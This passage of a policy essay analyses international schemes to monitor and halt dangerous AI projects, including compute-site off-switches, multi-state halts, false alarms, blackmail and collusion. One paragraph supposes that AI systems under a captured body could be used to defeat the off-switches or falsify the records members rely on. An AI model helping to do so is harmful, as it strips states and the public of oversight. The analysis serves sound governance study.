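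Citizen reporting uses informants, as the Stasi did, but they inform on the government instead of on their neighbours. It needs no cameras, and operators learn about someone's private life only if a citizen chooses to report it.

People rarely speak out when the penalty is severe. In 1986, the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed about 40,000 people at its height, but Western governments learned its true size only from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989. If an average of 20,000 people worked there after 1975, when the treaty banning such weapons took effect, that amounts to about 280,000 person-years of work before the first defection.

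Good legal protection might make insiders a hundred times more likely to speak out. Even so, a secret laboratory with 20 employees would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure each year (20 × 100/280,000). Automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses further.

Some reports are also false. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States used to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An international authority would have to check such reports, which usually means sending inspectors.

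### A halt for every coalition

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give many states the power to monitor dangerous AI projects and stop them. It builds on *mutual assured AI malfunction*, the idea that states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that such threats would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, because it is unclear what would justify an attack, states can see little of one another's work, and a victim may not know who attacked it.

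The 2026 strategy would make AI projects easier to see and stop. An international body would bring most of the world's frontier computing to a few remote sites and coordinate the development of advanced AI there. It would monitor everything the AI systems exchanged with the outside world. Members would share the technology developed at these sites. If a member misused AI, the body could cut off that member's access, first to the best models and eventually to computing in general. The body itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer.

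Member states would hold a separate set of off-switches. The proposal suggests that about 30 per cent of these states, acting together, could shut the computing down even if the body objected. If the switches failed, a state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities partly for this reason.

With 30 members, any nine could order a halt. A faction that captured the central body would therefore need to win over or disable at least 22 members to prevent a halt. That is much better protection than a council of two governments offers.

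The body would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority in 1952. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the member governments refused. States can evidently restrain a powerful international body, but the High Authority had no army or superior technology to resist them with.

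Whoever controlled the AI body might have the world's best AI systems and could use them to find flaws in the off-switches or falsify the records that members relied on. The strategy predicts that undermining a rival's nuclear deterrent would take more than three to five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That may be right for submarines and mobile missiles, but a software switch could fail much sooner. Members would need a way to stop the sites without relying on the body's equipment. Few states could do this, so the others would ultimately rely on a handful of military powers.

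The strategy also protects governments from one another better than it protects citizens from governments. The body would hold detailed records of how people used AI. If all the members wanted to search those records for people who used AI to write leaflets, none of them would have a reason to press the switch.

### False alarms and ransom

Any party that can order a halt can order one by mistake. If each of 30 members could shut down the sites alone, and each raised a false alarm once in 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a given year would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. Requiring nine members to agree would nearly eliminate this risk if their mistakes were independent. But they would all be reading the same records, so one unusual but harmless training run could alarm many of them at once.

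A halt of a few weeks would be expensive but reversible, unlike a mistaken missile strike. One proposal is for states to announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention while the system is still being negotiated. A government that names an exact threshold may feel obliged to attack once a rival crosses it. But if several states can strike, the most nervous of them effectively sets the threshold, and the others have to guess where it is.

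Members could also use a halt to bargain. The body would distribute computing power by quota, and nine members who thought their quotas too small could shut everything down until they got more. If the nine used 5 per cent of the computing power between them, the other 21 members would lose 19 times as much computing as they did. In 1965, France withdrew its ministers from the Council of the European Communities for about seven months. Staying away was enough to win it an informal right to block decisions that affected its vital interests.

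Designers could make a halt lapse after two weeks unless a majority confirmed it. They could also keep the states that called the halt cut off longer than everyone else. Both rules would discourage blackmail, but they would also discourage justified halts, and a majority involved in the abuse could confirm the halt to keep it going past two weeks.

### Collusion

Rivals who watch each other may still cooperate against everyone else. In a 2015 paper, Coe and Vaynman argued that the nuclear non-proliferation regime began largely as collusion between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union competed almost everywhere, but both stood to lose influence when other states acquired nuclear weapons, so they worked together to prevent it.

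In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and it abandoned the site. This probably made the world safer. But South Africa could not stop American or Soviet tests, which continued.

A standard economic model of cartels gives some idea of when such cooperation can last. Suppose n monitors share the benefits of dominance equally. One that breaks ranks takes the whole benefit for a single period, after which the arrangement collapses and it gets nothing more. Each monitor prefers to stay loyal if

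(1/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means n ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where δ is again the weight of the next period. If states value next year at 80 per cent of this year and need a year to notice a betrayal, at most five can collude. If they notice within a month, δ for each monthly period is about 0.98, and the limit rises to 54. The model ignores ideology, elections and changes in strength, but it points to an awkward possibility. When monitors can see one another clearly, they can also quickly catch any member that breaks ranks to help an outsider.

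In the 1970s, the military governments of Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and several neighbours shared intelligence about one another's exiled dissidents in Operation Condor, and kidnapped or killed many of them. Having several governments involved instead of one didn't protect the dissidents, because all of those governments wanted to silence them.

### A runaway member and a gap in the map

Mutual monitoring can also fail because one member becomes much stronger than the rest. Daley notes that a state that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring. Monitoring could itself create that expectation by showing the leader how far ahead it is. The leader might then withdraw and rely on its own sensors, as the United States did when it left Open Skies. The other members could stop sharing data with it, but that would be a weak punishment if it no longer needed them.

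Even a loyal member might be careless. If each of 40 members had a 99 per cent chance of preventing the release of a deadly pathogen from its territory in a given year, the chance that all 40 succeeded would be about 67 per cent (0.99⁴⁰). A single operator could make mistakes too, but it could apply the most careful member's standards everywhere.

Overlapping monitors can make up for one another's gaps when the evidence crosses borders. Foreign stations can detect a large nuclear explosion in China even if China withholds its own data, and sales records in several countries can help trace AI chips. For dangers of this kind, a group of monitors may be enough, and it leaves each state much more independent than a central operator would.

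Someone assembling a bomb from household materials leaves nothing for a neighbouring country to detect. To make up for a negligent government, foreign monitors would need to see inside its citizens' homes and send in officers when the local police did nothing. Many governments would refuse to allow this, just as Russia refused flights over Chechnya. If the other countries imposed monitoring by force, as they might on a state that tried to leave the system, the strongest of them would probably take charge of the operation.
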